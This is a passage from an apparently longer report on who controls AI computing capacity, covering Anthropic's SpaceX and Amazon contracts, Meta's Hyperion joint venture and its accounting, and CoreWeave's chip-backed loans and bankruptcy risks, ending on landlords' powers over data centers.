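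Colossus 1 is a poor example for that claim. Anthropic can use the machines and keep others off them while the agreement lasts, but after giving 90 days' notice, SpaceX can reassign them to another customer, use them itself, or sell them. SpaceX would have an immediate use for the chips because it trains its Grok models at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity.

Rainier fits the claim better, because Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts until 2036 and has no comparable exit. But if the contract promises only an amount of computing, and not a particular building, Amazon may be able to move Anthropic's work to another site and use Rainier for something else. Amazon also designs Rainier's Trainium chips, so it would decide what the next generation looks like even if a tenant had the site to itself for ten years.

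Anthropic's strategy suggests that it sees limits to renting from cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and has partners provide the land, power and staff to run them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying reporting by Fortune, says the aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic. The plan keeps commitments for space separate from commitments for hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), so Anthropic can secure the building early and order the chips later, when it knows better what it needs.

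That lets Anthropic choose the machines after choosing the site, which a cloud customer usually can't do. Anthropic also takes on more risk. If demand falls, it will owe rent on buildings as well as chips, and it will still depend on partners to keep the sites running.

### Can a competing supplier cut off a developer?

SpaceX could legally cut off Anthropic in the first half of 2027. Neither company has reported giving notice, according to Infobae. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the SpaceX contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

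Replacing a cluster of that size takes much longer than ninety days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX ended the contract at the first opportunity, Anthropic would have to cover the gap with whatever capacity it could find at short notice, regardless of price.

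SpaceX would also lose revenue if it ended the agreements. Kutgun Maral, an Evercore ISI analyst cited in *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* (2026), calculates that Anthropic's fees at full delivery equal 25 to 28 percent of the revenue SpaceX expects for the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic could also end the agreements. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity first, because it appears to cost more than the rest and Anthropic has told investors it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. But the newsletter adds that the SpaceX agreements may be the ones that last if the suppliers of that long-term capacity cannot borrow the money to build it.

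Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, but their contracts make it much harder for them to stop service suddenly. Infobae, relaying a report by Data Center Dynamics, describes the three contracts as mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. To stop, a supplier would need to show such a breach or use any right it has to suspend service.

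Cloud companies can refuse to sell a customer more capacity without breaking a contract or giving a notice period. According to Asianet Newsable, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly view it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it requires. This matters to Anthropic because it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to the prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

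AI developers without enough long-term capacity can end up paying more for compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Short-term compute was only part of the reason, because Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

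Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another source of influence because they resell Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to their customers. Mint reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' clouds. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money on their shares if they damaged its business.

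Those shares give them little direct control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners, and that a single share held by its founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. According to Mint, Amazon can own at most 12 percent of Anthropic and has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Amazon has more influence as a supplier and a source of funds. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion installments that each depend on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity.

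### Debts, chips and the cost of leaving

Take-or-pay contracts make the developer depend on its customers to pay its suppliers. Anthropic's obligations are fixed, but most of its sales come from business customers who pay by use and can often cut back or leave with little notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

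The danger is not immediate, because Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers this the most striking new fact in the prospectus. If quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17.0 billion, it would total about $68 billion over a year, close to the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months. The larger payments come later, and Anthropic must keep growing to meet them.

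Suppliers face the same risk with their customers. CoreWeave got most of its 2025 revenue from one customer, and a cloud company in that position cannot easily enforce its contract strictly. If the customer is failing, demanding full payment may hasten the failure and leave the supplier with machines that no one is renting. So the customer may be able to renegotiate a contract that it has no right to cancel.

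How much losing a tenant would hurt a supplier depends partly on its chips. Most AI developers know how to use Nvidia's chips, so SpaceX has some basis for its claim that it could easily find new tenants. Amazon would have a harder time finding them for its Trainium chips. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, shortly after Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon had about 1.4 million in total. The figures are for slightly different dates, but they suggest that Anthropic was using most of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

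Developers also come to depend on the cloud company's chips. Software tuned for one type of chip can run slowly, or not at all, on another, and rewriting it takes engineers and time. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations, according to IT Brief Australia's *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (2026). Leaving Amazon becomes more expensive each year that Anthropic optimizes its models for these chips.

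Anthropic tries to limit its dependence on any one supplier by running its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. UA.News reports that the company has built its own software layer to distribute work among them, which should make it easier to shift work when one supplier raises prices or can't provide enough capacity. But a developer can shift work only if it has spare capacity on other chips. Anthropic also still depends on Google when it leases TPUs through Broadcom, because Google designs the chips.

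## Who controls a data center owned by a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle?

A company can run a data center that it only partly owns. Meta owns 20 percent of Hyperion, the campus it is building in Louisiana, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80 percent. But Meta manages the construction, will manage the finished property and has leased all of it, so it will decide what runs there as long as it keeps the leases. The funds have more say over what happens if Meta leaves.

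### How Meta and Blue Owl formed the venture

Meta started the project on its own. According to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, the project company, Laidley LLC, was still a Meta subsidiary when Louisiana's utility regulator approved new power generation for the site in August 2025. Two months later, Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture with the Blue Owl funds. Meta (2025) announced that the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and that Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

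The $3 billion brought the two sides' stakes to 80 and 20 percent. The calculation is simpler for a second venture, which Meta (2026) announced in July with the asset manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta contributes land and construction work worth about $2.3 billion, BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash, and Meta then takes out about $1 billion. That leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion in the venture, or about a fifth.

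From then on, each side pays its share of the remaining costs. Hyperion's budget is about $27 billion, which makes Blue Owl's share $21.6 billion and Meta's $5.4 billion. The budget covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections but not servers, so Meta will presumably supply the chips itself.

Most of the money on Blue Owl's side comes from lenders. A holding company called Beignet Investor owns the 80 percent interest and sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. The bond manager PIMCO was among the buyers. *Study*, by the pseudonymous finance blogger findvalue23, instead describes Beignet as the joint venture itself, 20 percent owned by Meta. The Journal's version fits better with Meta's announcement, in which the debt is part of the capital Blue Owl raises.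 In that version, the bondholders lent to Blue Owl's side of the venture, not Meta's.

Beignet borrowed $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the budget, probably mostly to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent in June 2029. At the 6.58 percent rate that findvalue23 reports, the interest is about $1.8 billion a year and will total about $6.5 billion by that date.

### What Meta owes if it leaves

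Each of Meta's leases runs for four years, and Meta can extend it to a total of 20. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for the first quarter, lists $12.31 billion of rent for the initial terms, or about $3.1 billion a year. The total is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so if the leases were the bondholders' only protection, Meta could leave in 2033 before its rent had covered the debt.

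Meta reduced that risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up part of any fall in the campus's value if Meta leaves. If Meta ends or does not renew the lease on a building, and certain other conditions are met, Meta owes at most the difference between a threshold set for that building and the building's value at the time. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

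Suppose a vehicle owns one building that cost $10 billion, and the tenant leaves at the end of the fourth year. By then the guarantee threshold has fallen from $10 billion to $8.5 billion, and the vehicle still owes its lenders $8 billion.

| What the building is worth when the tenant leaves | What the tenant pays | What the vehicle has in total |
|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | nothing | $9 billion |
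| $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| $2 billion | $6.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

The vehicle can repay its lenders in all three cases, as long as the tenant can pay. In the last two, the tenant bears the whole loss below $8.5 billion, although it may own only a fifth of the building.

Leaving may still be worthwhile because the tenant stops paying rent, but it costs more if the building has lost value. A slump in demand for computing would reduce both the tenant's need for the building and its value to anyone else, so leaving would cost the most when the tenant is most likely to want to leave.

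At the end of March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion, which is more than the campus will cost to build. The figure combines Meta's investment so far, its remaining share of the costs, the initial rent and the full guarantee. Meta does not consider a payment under the guarantee probable and has recorded no liability for it.

Meta may also carry some of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, Meta must cover costs above 105 percent of the budget and must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, receiving credits in return. Neither term appears in Meta's description of the venture in its quarterly report.

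### Decisions that need the investors' consent

Under a joint venture agreement, one party, the manager, usually runs the site day to day, but a few listed major decisions also need the other investors' consent. Meta's quarterly report shows who does some of the work at Hyperion and which decisions Meta says it cannot direct, but it does not list the decisions that need the other investors' consent.

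| Decision | Common arrangement | At Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Daily running | The manager decides | Meta manages the property |
| Budget | The manager proposes it and the investors approve it | Not given |
| New tenant | The manager looks for one and the investors approve the lease | Meta says it does not have the power to direct this |
| Sale | The investors must agree, or one side may force a sale after some years | Meta says it does not have the power to direct this |
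| Refinancing | The investors must agree, and often existing lenders too | Not given, but Beignet owes the bonds |
| Replacing the manager | The investors may dismiss it for a serious failure, and sometimes for any reason | Not given |

A consent right is usually only a veto. In the hypothetical campus example, the investment company can stop the joint venture from borrowing more or selling the business, but it can't make the cloud company run a particular job or give a customer priority.

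Whoever has the right to replace the manager could put its own people in charge of the site. That right would have less effect at Hyperion than at a site where the manager has no other role, because Meta is also the tenant. If the funds could dismiss Meta as property manager, Meta would still have its own servers in the buildings and run its own software on them, while the new manager would handle cooling and physical access.

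If Meta does not renew, the funds would then have a say in who uses the campus's capacity, which S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts at more than two gigawatts.

### Two accounting tests

A company that controls another business normally has to consolidate it, which means adding all of its assets and debts to the company's own balance sheet. Usually, the company with most of the votes has control. Hyperion's venture is what accountants call a variable interest entity, for which votes are a poor guide. A company must consolidate such an entity if it passes both parts of a test:

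- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It must absorb losses, or may receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta has up to $46 billion at risk, so it almost certainly passes the second part of the test, and the result depends on the first. Meta decided that the activities that matter most are finding later tenants and selling the buildings. It says it does not have the power to direct those activities, so it does not consolidate the venture.

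The case for Meta's view is that a data center can last for decades while the initial leases last four years, so the investors' returns depend heavily on what the campus can earn without Meta. But Meta designs the campus, runs it and decides whether to renew, so the investors may never need another tenant. Meta's guarantee also weakens its argument, because Meta may have to cover the loss if the campus loses value, and the funds would then be making decisions about a sale partly at Meta's expense.

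EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially hard to audit. Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist, called this a "red flag". *Beyond the hype*, by the newsletter writers deepquarry and McKenna, agrees that investors should pay attention to the label but cautions that it is not evidence of aggressive accounting. It takes no position on whether Meta is right. In December 2025, an official in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's office of the chief accountant said that data center ventures may need careful evaluation under this test.

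Under the second test, a contract is a lease if the customer pays for the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time. The asset must be a particular one that the supplier cannot freely swap for another. The customer must also get nearly all the benefit from using it and decide how and for what purpose to use it.

Meta's contracts for the buildings at Hyperion fit this definition of a lease. A contract with a cloud company for a quantity of computing often doesn't, because the cloud company can choose which machines to use and move work between them. The customer is then buying a service, which does not go on its balance sheet as a lease would.

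A tenant generally records a lease on its balance sheet when it can start using the asset. In 2029, Meta will therefore record a liability for the rent it expects to pay, including any extensions it is reasonably certain to use, but not the $27.3 billion that Beignet borrowed.

According to its accounts, Meta controls the use of the campus but not the venture that owns it. Both can be true because the lease test depends on who uses the buildings, while the consolidation test depends on who makes the decisions that most affect the venture's returns.

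On the invented campus, the cloud company would probably have to consolidate the joint venture because it manages the venture and rents out the chips. The investment company can veto a sale, but accountants give little weight to vetoes that only protect an investor's money. If the cloud company wanted the venture off its balance sheet, the parties could shorten its lease on the chips and let the investment company choose who rents them next. The auditor might then decide that the cloud company doesn't have to consolidate the venture, even though the engineers, machines and customer would be the same.

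### Colossus 2 and Abilene

At Colossus 2, xAI's data center near Memphis, the special purpose vehicle owns chips instead of buildings. According to findvalue23, xAI announced a $20 billion financing package in October 2025, with about $7.5 billion in equity and $12.5 billion in debt. The vehicle buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI for five years. The lenders have a claim on the chips, not on xAI's other assets.

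Nvidia put about $2 billion into the vehicle, so it both sells the chips and partly owns the company that buys them. The blogger thinks this gives Nvidia longer-term control over where its chips go. But its investment is only about a quarter of the equity, and we can't tell whether it gives Nvidia any control without knowing what consent rights came with it.

It is reasonable for Epoch AI to count these chips as xAI's while the lease lasts, since xAI runs them in its own data center. Anthropic also rents capacity at the site. If that capacity includes the vehicle's chips, the vehicle owns them, xAI leases them, and Anthropic uses them. The lease would then determine whether xAI needed the vehicle's permission to rent them out.

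Abilene's ownership chain runs from the owners of the buildings through Oracle to OpenAI, and is longer than Hyperion's. No single company at Abilene is part-owner, manager, tenant and user, as Meta is at Hyperion.

| | Hyperion | Colossus 2 chips | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investors own | Buildings, power and cooling | Nvidia chips | Buildings |
| Tenant | Meta | xAI | Oracle |
| Lease | 4 years, extendable to 20 | 5 years | 15 years |
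| Who decides what the chips run | Meta | xAI, or Anthropic for the capacity it rents | OpenAI, within its contract with Oracle |
| What the investors have if the tenant leaves | Buildings without servers | Used chips in another company's data center | Buildings without servers |

If OpenAI stopped using Abilene, Oracle would still owe the rent, so the investors have 15 years of income from Oracle without a guarantee like Meta's. A campus in Michigan has a similar arrangement. According to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026), a special-purpose company set up by Related Digital and Blackstone is borrowing $14 billion to build it. Oracle has leased all four buildings and is also responsible for taxes, insurance and maintenance, and its parent company guarantees the rent. Investors in that position have little reason to get involved in running the site.

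### Do these vehicles hide control or spread risk?

Critics say Meta's accounts understate its role. Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* reports that investors and lawmakers argue that Meta's expertise gives it control in practice. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the finance magazine IFR, argues that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the risk the bond buyers thought they were taking. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself according to findvalue23, largely because of Meta's guarantees. If investors treat the bonds almost like Meta's own debt, the critics have a point about the accounts.

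Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of March 2026, and Beignet's bonds would increase that by nearly half. Consolidating the venture might not add all of the bond debt to Meta's balance sheet, though, because the borrower is Beignet, the holding company above the venture.

Meta pays extra for this arrangement. The blogger findvalue23 notes that one of Meta's own bonds cost it 5.44 percent a year, while the Beignet bonds pay 6.58 percent. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year, and Meta bears much of it through its rent. The blogger thinks Meta accepts the cost to keep its borrowing capacity for later, while Meta says it values the flexibility of the short leases. These explanations are hard to separate because short leases also support Meta's case for not consolidating.

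Meta's control is easier to see than critics suggest, because Meta announced that it would manage and occupy the whole campus, and its quarterly report includes its stake, guarantee and maximum loss. Earthjustice's complaint about timing is stronger. It argues in its motion to the Louisiana regulator that Meta changed the financing "fundamentally", probably before the vote to approve the power plants. The regulator may therefore have approved the plants believing that the customer would remain wholly owned by Meta.

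The investors take on some of the risk, but less than their 80 percent share implies, because Meta's guarantee protects them from most of any fall in the campus's value for 16 years. They still bear the risk that Meta cannot pay, that the guarantee's conditions are not met, or that the campus loses value after the guarantee expires in about 2045. If the bonds mature in 2049, as findvalue23 assumes, the bondholders will have no such protection for the last four years, when they will depend on the value of a campus designed in the mid-2020s.

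## What can lenders do if a loan secured on AI chips goes unpaid?

If a borrower stops paying, lenders with a claim on its chips can demand repayment of the whole debt, take the chips and sell them. But chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders would often recover more by leaving the chips in place and finding someone else to run them for the same customer. CoreWeave is the best-documented case because it files many of its loan agreements with the SEC, with some terms blacked out. Since July 2023, it has borrowed through SPVs that own chips.

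### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave uses a separate SPV for each of its recent chip loans. The SPV owns the chips, holds the customer contracts and borrows most of the cost. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan signed in May, the lenders advance 71.42 percent of the cost of the equipment and its installation, plus fees. They release the money only once the chips are at or near the data center and the halls have a power supply secured for the length of the customer contract.

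In return, the lenders get a first-priority lien (a legal claim that secures a debt) on nearly everything the SPV has, including the chips, customer contracts, bank accounts and any data center leases that CoreWeave has transferred to it. They also get a lien on all the shares in the SPV. The SPV must give them the serial numbers of its server racks within 60 days of each borrowing.

The agreement doesn't always require the SPV to hold title to the chips. If the chips are part of a tax-exemption arrangement, the other party to that arrangement, typically a local public body, can be the nominal owner, provided that the SPV or its lenders have a first-priority lien on the chips.

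The SPV also makes promises, called covenants, that restrict it from the first day, even while it pays on time. With narrow exceptions, it can't sell the chips, serve customers outside its two contracts or borrow more than $25 million elsewhere. It needs the lenders' consent to cancel a customer contract if that would seriously harm its business. These covenants give lenders several vetoes over the machines, but lenders can't decide what runs on them.

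### The customer matters more than CoreWeave

Lenders charge CoreWeave very different rates depending on who rents the chips. The rates below are percentage points above a benchmark, usually SOFR, the overnight rate that many dollar loans follow.

| Loan | Amount | Rate above benchmark | Matures | Customers | CoreWeave's own guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4.00 | August 2030 | OpenAI | Yes |
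| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25, or a fixed rate | March 2032 | Meta | Only for specified "bad acts" |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 | November 2031 | Two companies below investment grade | Full |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 | September 2031 | Several, on contracts averaging three years | – |
| On offer in early December 2026 | $4.3 billion | 3.25 | After six years | Meta | – |

According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised on the March loan, it was the first loan secured on AI chips to receive an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that the company is liable under this loan only for the listed bad acts. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that it guarantees the whole May loan, yet lenders charge twice the margin of the March loan. They evidently value Meta's promise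 to pay for computing more than CoreWeave's promise to repay.

Bond investors have become much more worried about CoreWeave than its chip lenders have. In late November 2026, the prices of contracts that insure against a CoreWeave default implied that the company had a more than 70 percent chance of defaulting within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. These prices overstate the odds somewhat because sellers also charge for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar, as The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reported, but its chip loans traded at about their full value.

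The two prices are connected because customers' payments go toward the SPVs' debts first, and CoreWeave's bondholders depend on what is left. CoreWeave (2026) reported $640 million of interest in the second quarter, about 25% of its $2.575 billion in revenue.

### When the chips are worth less than the debt

Suppose a borrower takes out a $750 million loan secured on $1 billion of chips and repays a fifth of the loan each year, while the chips' resale value falls by 35 percent a year. The last column shows the value accountants would record if they spread the cost of the chips evenly over six years, the useful life assumed in the May agreement.

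| End of year | Debt left | Resale value | Surplus or shortfall | Accounting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $650 million | +$50 million | $833 million |
| 2 | $450 million | $423 million | −$27 million | $667 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $275 million | −$25 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $150 million | $179 million | +$29 million | $333 million |

In years two and three, the lenders could not recover their money by selling the chips, so repayment depends on the customer contract. The accounts would not show this shortfall because the chips' recorded value is always far above the debt.

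The result is sensitive to the assumed 35 percent annual fall in resale value. If the fall were 32 percent a year, the chips would cover the debt at the end of every year. At 45 percent, they would not cover it at any year-end until the loan was repaid. Lending 71.42 percent of the cost on the same schedule would shrink the two shortfalls to about $6 million and $11 million. But part of that cost is installation, which has no resale value, and a default is most likely when demand for computing is weak and other owners are selling too.

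The August 2026 loan leaves lenders more exposed to this problem because it lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it average three. In the example, a three-year contract would end with $300 million still owed on chips worth $275 million. CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the chips to others when they end, and it presents the deal as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) notes that CoreWeave paid more for this loan than for its other recent ones.

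### From trapped cash to a sale

Lenders gain some power over the borrower's cash before anyone misses a payment. Under the May agreement, customers' fees go into an account that the lenders' agent has the right to take over. The SPV uses the money to pay for rent, power and insurance, and to repay its loan. It can pass the rest to CoreWeave only if there is no default and a reserve account holds the next three months' interest and one month's principal. A breach of a customer contract serious enough to allow termination counts as a "cash trap event", and there is a separate account for holding the money back.

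From late 2026, the SPV's income after running costs must also be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, measured over three months. The minimum for the March loan is 1.15. At 1.34, the SPV would break the covenant even though its income was still about a third more than its debt payments, which gives lenders time to negotiate while money is still coming in.

CoreWeave can fix some breaches by putting in more money. For example, it has 15 business days to refill the reserve account. Otherwise, the SPV needs a waiver or new terms, and lenders holding more than half of the loan can usually decide whether to agree. Those lenders may not be the banks that arranged the loan, because CoreWeave sold the May loan to a wide group of investors who can trade it. After a missed payment or a bankruptcy filing, they can sell their shares of the loan without the SPV's consent, but not to competitors the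 SPV has named, which keeps those companies from getting a vote.

CoreWeave's lenders have already changed the terms of several loans. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists a "Limited Waiver and Second Amendment" among the exhibits to CoreWeave's share prospectus. In February 2025, lenders on a 2024 chip loan agreed to CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025). CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2025) changed the July 2025 loan within five months of its closing. That loan pays for equipment that serves OpenAI, according to Chowdhry's *CoreWeave* (2025). Borrowers renegotiate for many reasons, including to borrow more, so none of these documents is evidence of a missed payment.

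If talks fail, the next step is enforcement, which can be triggered by losing a customer as well as by missing a payment. Under the May agreement, it is an immediate default if the customer contracts or a data center lease is terminated because of a breach. If a contract is only suspended, the SPV has 90 days to replace it with a similar one from a comparable company.

Lenders holding more than half of the loan can then have the agent demand immediate repayment. If they do so in the first year, the borrower also owes a premium based on the interest the lenders would have earned until the loan matured. The premium falls to 2 percent of the principal in the second year and 1 percent in the third. The agreement also gives lenders the remedies of the Uniform Commercial Code, the US state law that covers secured loans. They can tell customers to pay them directly, repossess the chips if they can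 do so without a breach of the peace, and sell the chips on commercially reasonable terms.

The most useful thing lenders can sell is probably the SPV itself. Another cloud company could buy its shares and get the chips, customer contracts and leases together, and the customer's work might not have to move. A customer with a change-of-control clause could still object. Selling the chips separately would destroy the value of the customer contract, which the lenders in the example need most in years two and three.

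### What bankruptcy changes

A bankruptcy filing stops most of this, because section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code imposes an automatic stay that bars creditors from collecting debts or seizing property without the court's permission. The company usually keeps running its business while it tries to agree on a plan with its creditors. Under the May agreement, a filing by the SPV makes the whole loan due at once, but the stay keeps the lenders from collecting it.

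A judge can lift the stay if the collateral is losing value and the borrower isn't compensating the lender. Chips that lose 35 percent of their value a year lose about 3.5 percent a month, so the $50 million surplus at the end of year one would disappear in a little over two months if the borrower made no payments. The judge may order payments to cover the loss instead of releasing the chips. The other main ground for lifting the stay is that the borrower has no equity in the property and doesn't need it to reorganize. The borrower in the example would have no equity in year two, but a cloud company can hardly reorganize without its chips.

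Lenders use an SPV partly to keep the chips out of the parent company's bankruptcy. The May agreement requires the SPV to present itself as a separate company and its directors to use independent judgment. But in 2009, the shopping mall owner General Growth Properties took many of its SPVs into bankruptcy with it, and a New York court refused to dismiss their cases, even though lenders argued that the SPVs were not in financial trouble.

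CoreWeave also manages the SPV's business under a services agreement. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep or reject most contracts that both sides still have to perform. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and rejected that agreement, the SPV could be solvent but have nobody to run its machines.

If the SPV itself went bankrupt, it could keep its contract with the AI developer that rents the chips by making good any past defaults and showing that it could perform. It could then usually transfer the contract to a buyer, even if the contract forbade transfers. The developer generally couldn't end the contract just because the SPV had filed for bankruptcy, so it would still owe any take-or-pay fees.

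If the SPV rejected the contract, the developer could claim damages, but unsecured creditors often get back only a fraction of what they are owed. The developer could also lose its reserved capacity and prepaid fees, and it would have to move its work to other machines at short notice. The SPV is most likely to reject the contract when rents have risen, because it or its buyer could earn more from another customer.

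A company that leases a building has more protection than a cloud customer. If its landlord goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, the company can stay for the rest of the term. This real estate rule does not cover cloud services, but a developer can get similar protection by contract if the lenders agree in advance to honor its agreement after they take over.

The customer's bankruptcy may be a greater risk to lenders than CoreWeave's, because a bankrupt developer could reject its contract and leave the lenders with the chips and an unsecured claim. In years two and three of the example, the lenders would lose the contract when the chips were worth less than the debt.

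If the court approves a sale, lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. If they win, they would own the chips and need someone to run them.

### Could lenders run the machines?

Banks and investment funds have no engineers who can operate a cluster of AI chips, so they would have to hire an operator or sell to one. The operator would need access to the building, a power supply and a control plane. The May agreement helps with only some of these needs.

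The agreement requires the SPV to make only "commercially reasonable efforts" to get "step-in rights letters" from its landlords. These letters typically let lenders take the tenant's place and pay overdue rent before the landlord ends the lease, but a landlord can refuse to sign. A lender without one could win the right to the chips and still have trouble entering the data hall. Landlords can also get into financial trouble themselves. Core Scientific, which hosts CoreWeave's machines in Georgia, has been through bankruptcy.

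The easiest option is for CoreWeave's own staff to keep running the machines for the lenders' benefit. That could work if CoreWeave had borrowed too much but its customers were still paying. Keeping the machines running would be harder if CoreWeave had closed or its engineers had left, because a new operator would need to install its own control plane and customers might have to adapt their software. Moving the chips is the slowest option, because they would need another building with suitable power and cooling, and they would lose value during the move.

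The bank in the hypothetical campus example would be worse off than CoreWeave's lenders, because the cloud company, not the SPV, holds the contract with the AI developer. The bank could take the chips and perhaps the cloud company's lease payments, but it would have no direct claim on the developer's fees.

Governments can also limit what lenders do with seized chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that billions of dollars of loans tied to Chinese firms were on hold because of new US restrictions on access to chips. If the law bars the customer from using the chips, lenders lose the income meant to repay them, and an export ban would reduce the number of possible buyers.

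### Nvidia's backstop

A chipmaker can reduce lenders' risk by promising to support its customers. Rallies' *CoreWeave Faces $15 Billion Debt Load*, a stock-research page, mentions a $6.3 billion "Nvidia backstop" behind CoreWeave's spending plans. Nvidia committed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Unlike a guarantor of CoreWeave's debts, who would have to pay lenders even if the data center had closed, Nvidia would pay only for machines that work, so lenders would still need someone to run them.

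The amount is also small compared with CoreWeave's spending, which The Business Times put at $30.65 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia, one of CoreWeave's largest investors, has a reason to prevent a forced sale, because large numbers of cheap used chips would compete with its new ones. But a collapse in demand for AI computing would both hurt Nvidia's sales and leave CoreWeave with unsold capacity.

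## What power do landlords and electricity suppliers hold?

Owners of AI chips need a building with enough electricity to run them, and they often rent one from a landlord. A landlord that controls the electricity and cooling could physically stop the machines, but it generally can't see what they are computing or assign them to another customer. The lease also limits when the landlord may cut off a tenant. A state has the most power before a site opens, because it can keep the site from connecting to the grid.

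### What the supplier provides

How much a tenant depends on its landlord varies with how much the landlord supplies.

| | Powered shell | Colocation | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Landlord | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Power | Landlord brings it to the building | Landlord delivers it to the servers | Cloud company |
| Cooling | Usually the tenant | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Machines | Tenant | Tenant | Cloud company |
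| Staff | Tenant | Landlord for the building, tenant for the machines | Cloud company |
| What the customer can take when it leaves | Machines and some of the equipment around them | Machines | Data and models |

Companies use the terms "lease" and "colocation" loosely. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the bitcoin miner's contracts with Fluidstack, a cloud company, as data center leases, while the attached press release describes them as colocation. A company can also be both a tenant and a supplier. Fluidstack is TeraWulf's tenant, and it supplies the same space, along with staff and services, to Anthropic.

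### What a lease lets the landlord do

Landlords can usually enter the halls to inspect and repair their equipment, with notice except in an emergency. The lease also limits how much power the tenant may draw. If the power or cooling fails, the tenant typically gets a rent reduction, which is usually worth much less than the lost computing time. After repeated failures, the tenant may be able to leave.

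If a tenant misses a payment, the landlord normally has to notify it and allow time to pay, called a cure period. Other companies sometimes have a right to cure too. TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela Data can't end Fluidstack's lease without first notifying Google, which guarantees some of Fluidstack's obligations. If rent is unpaid, Google has 15 days to say that it will pay, and then 30 days from receiving a correct invoice to do so.

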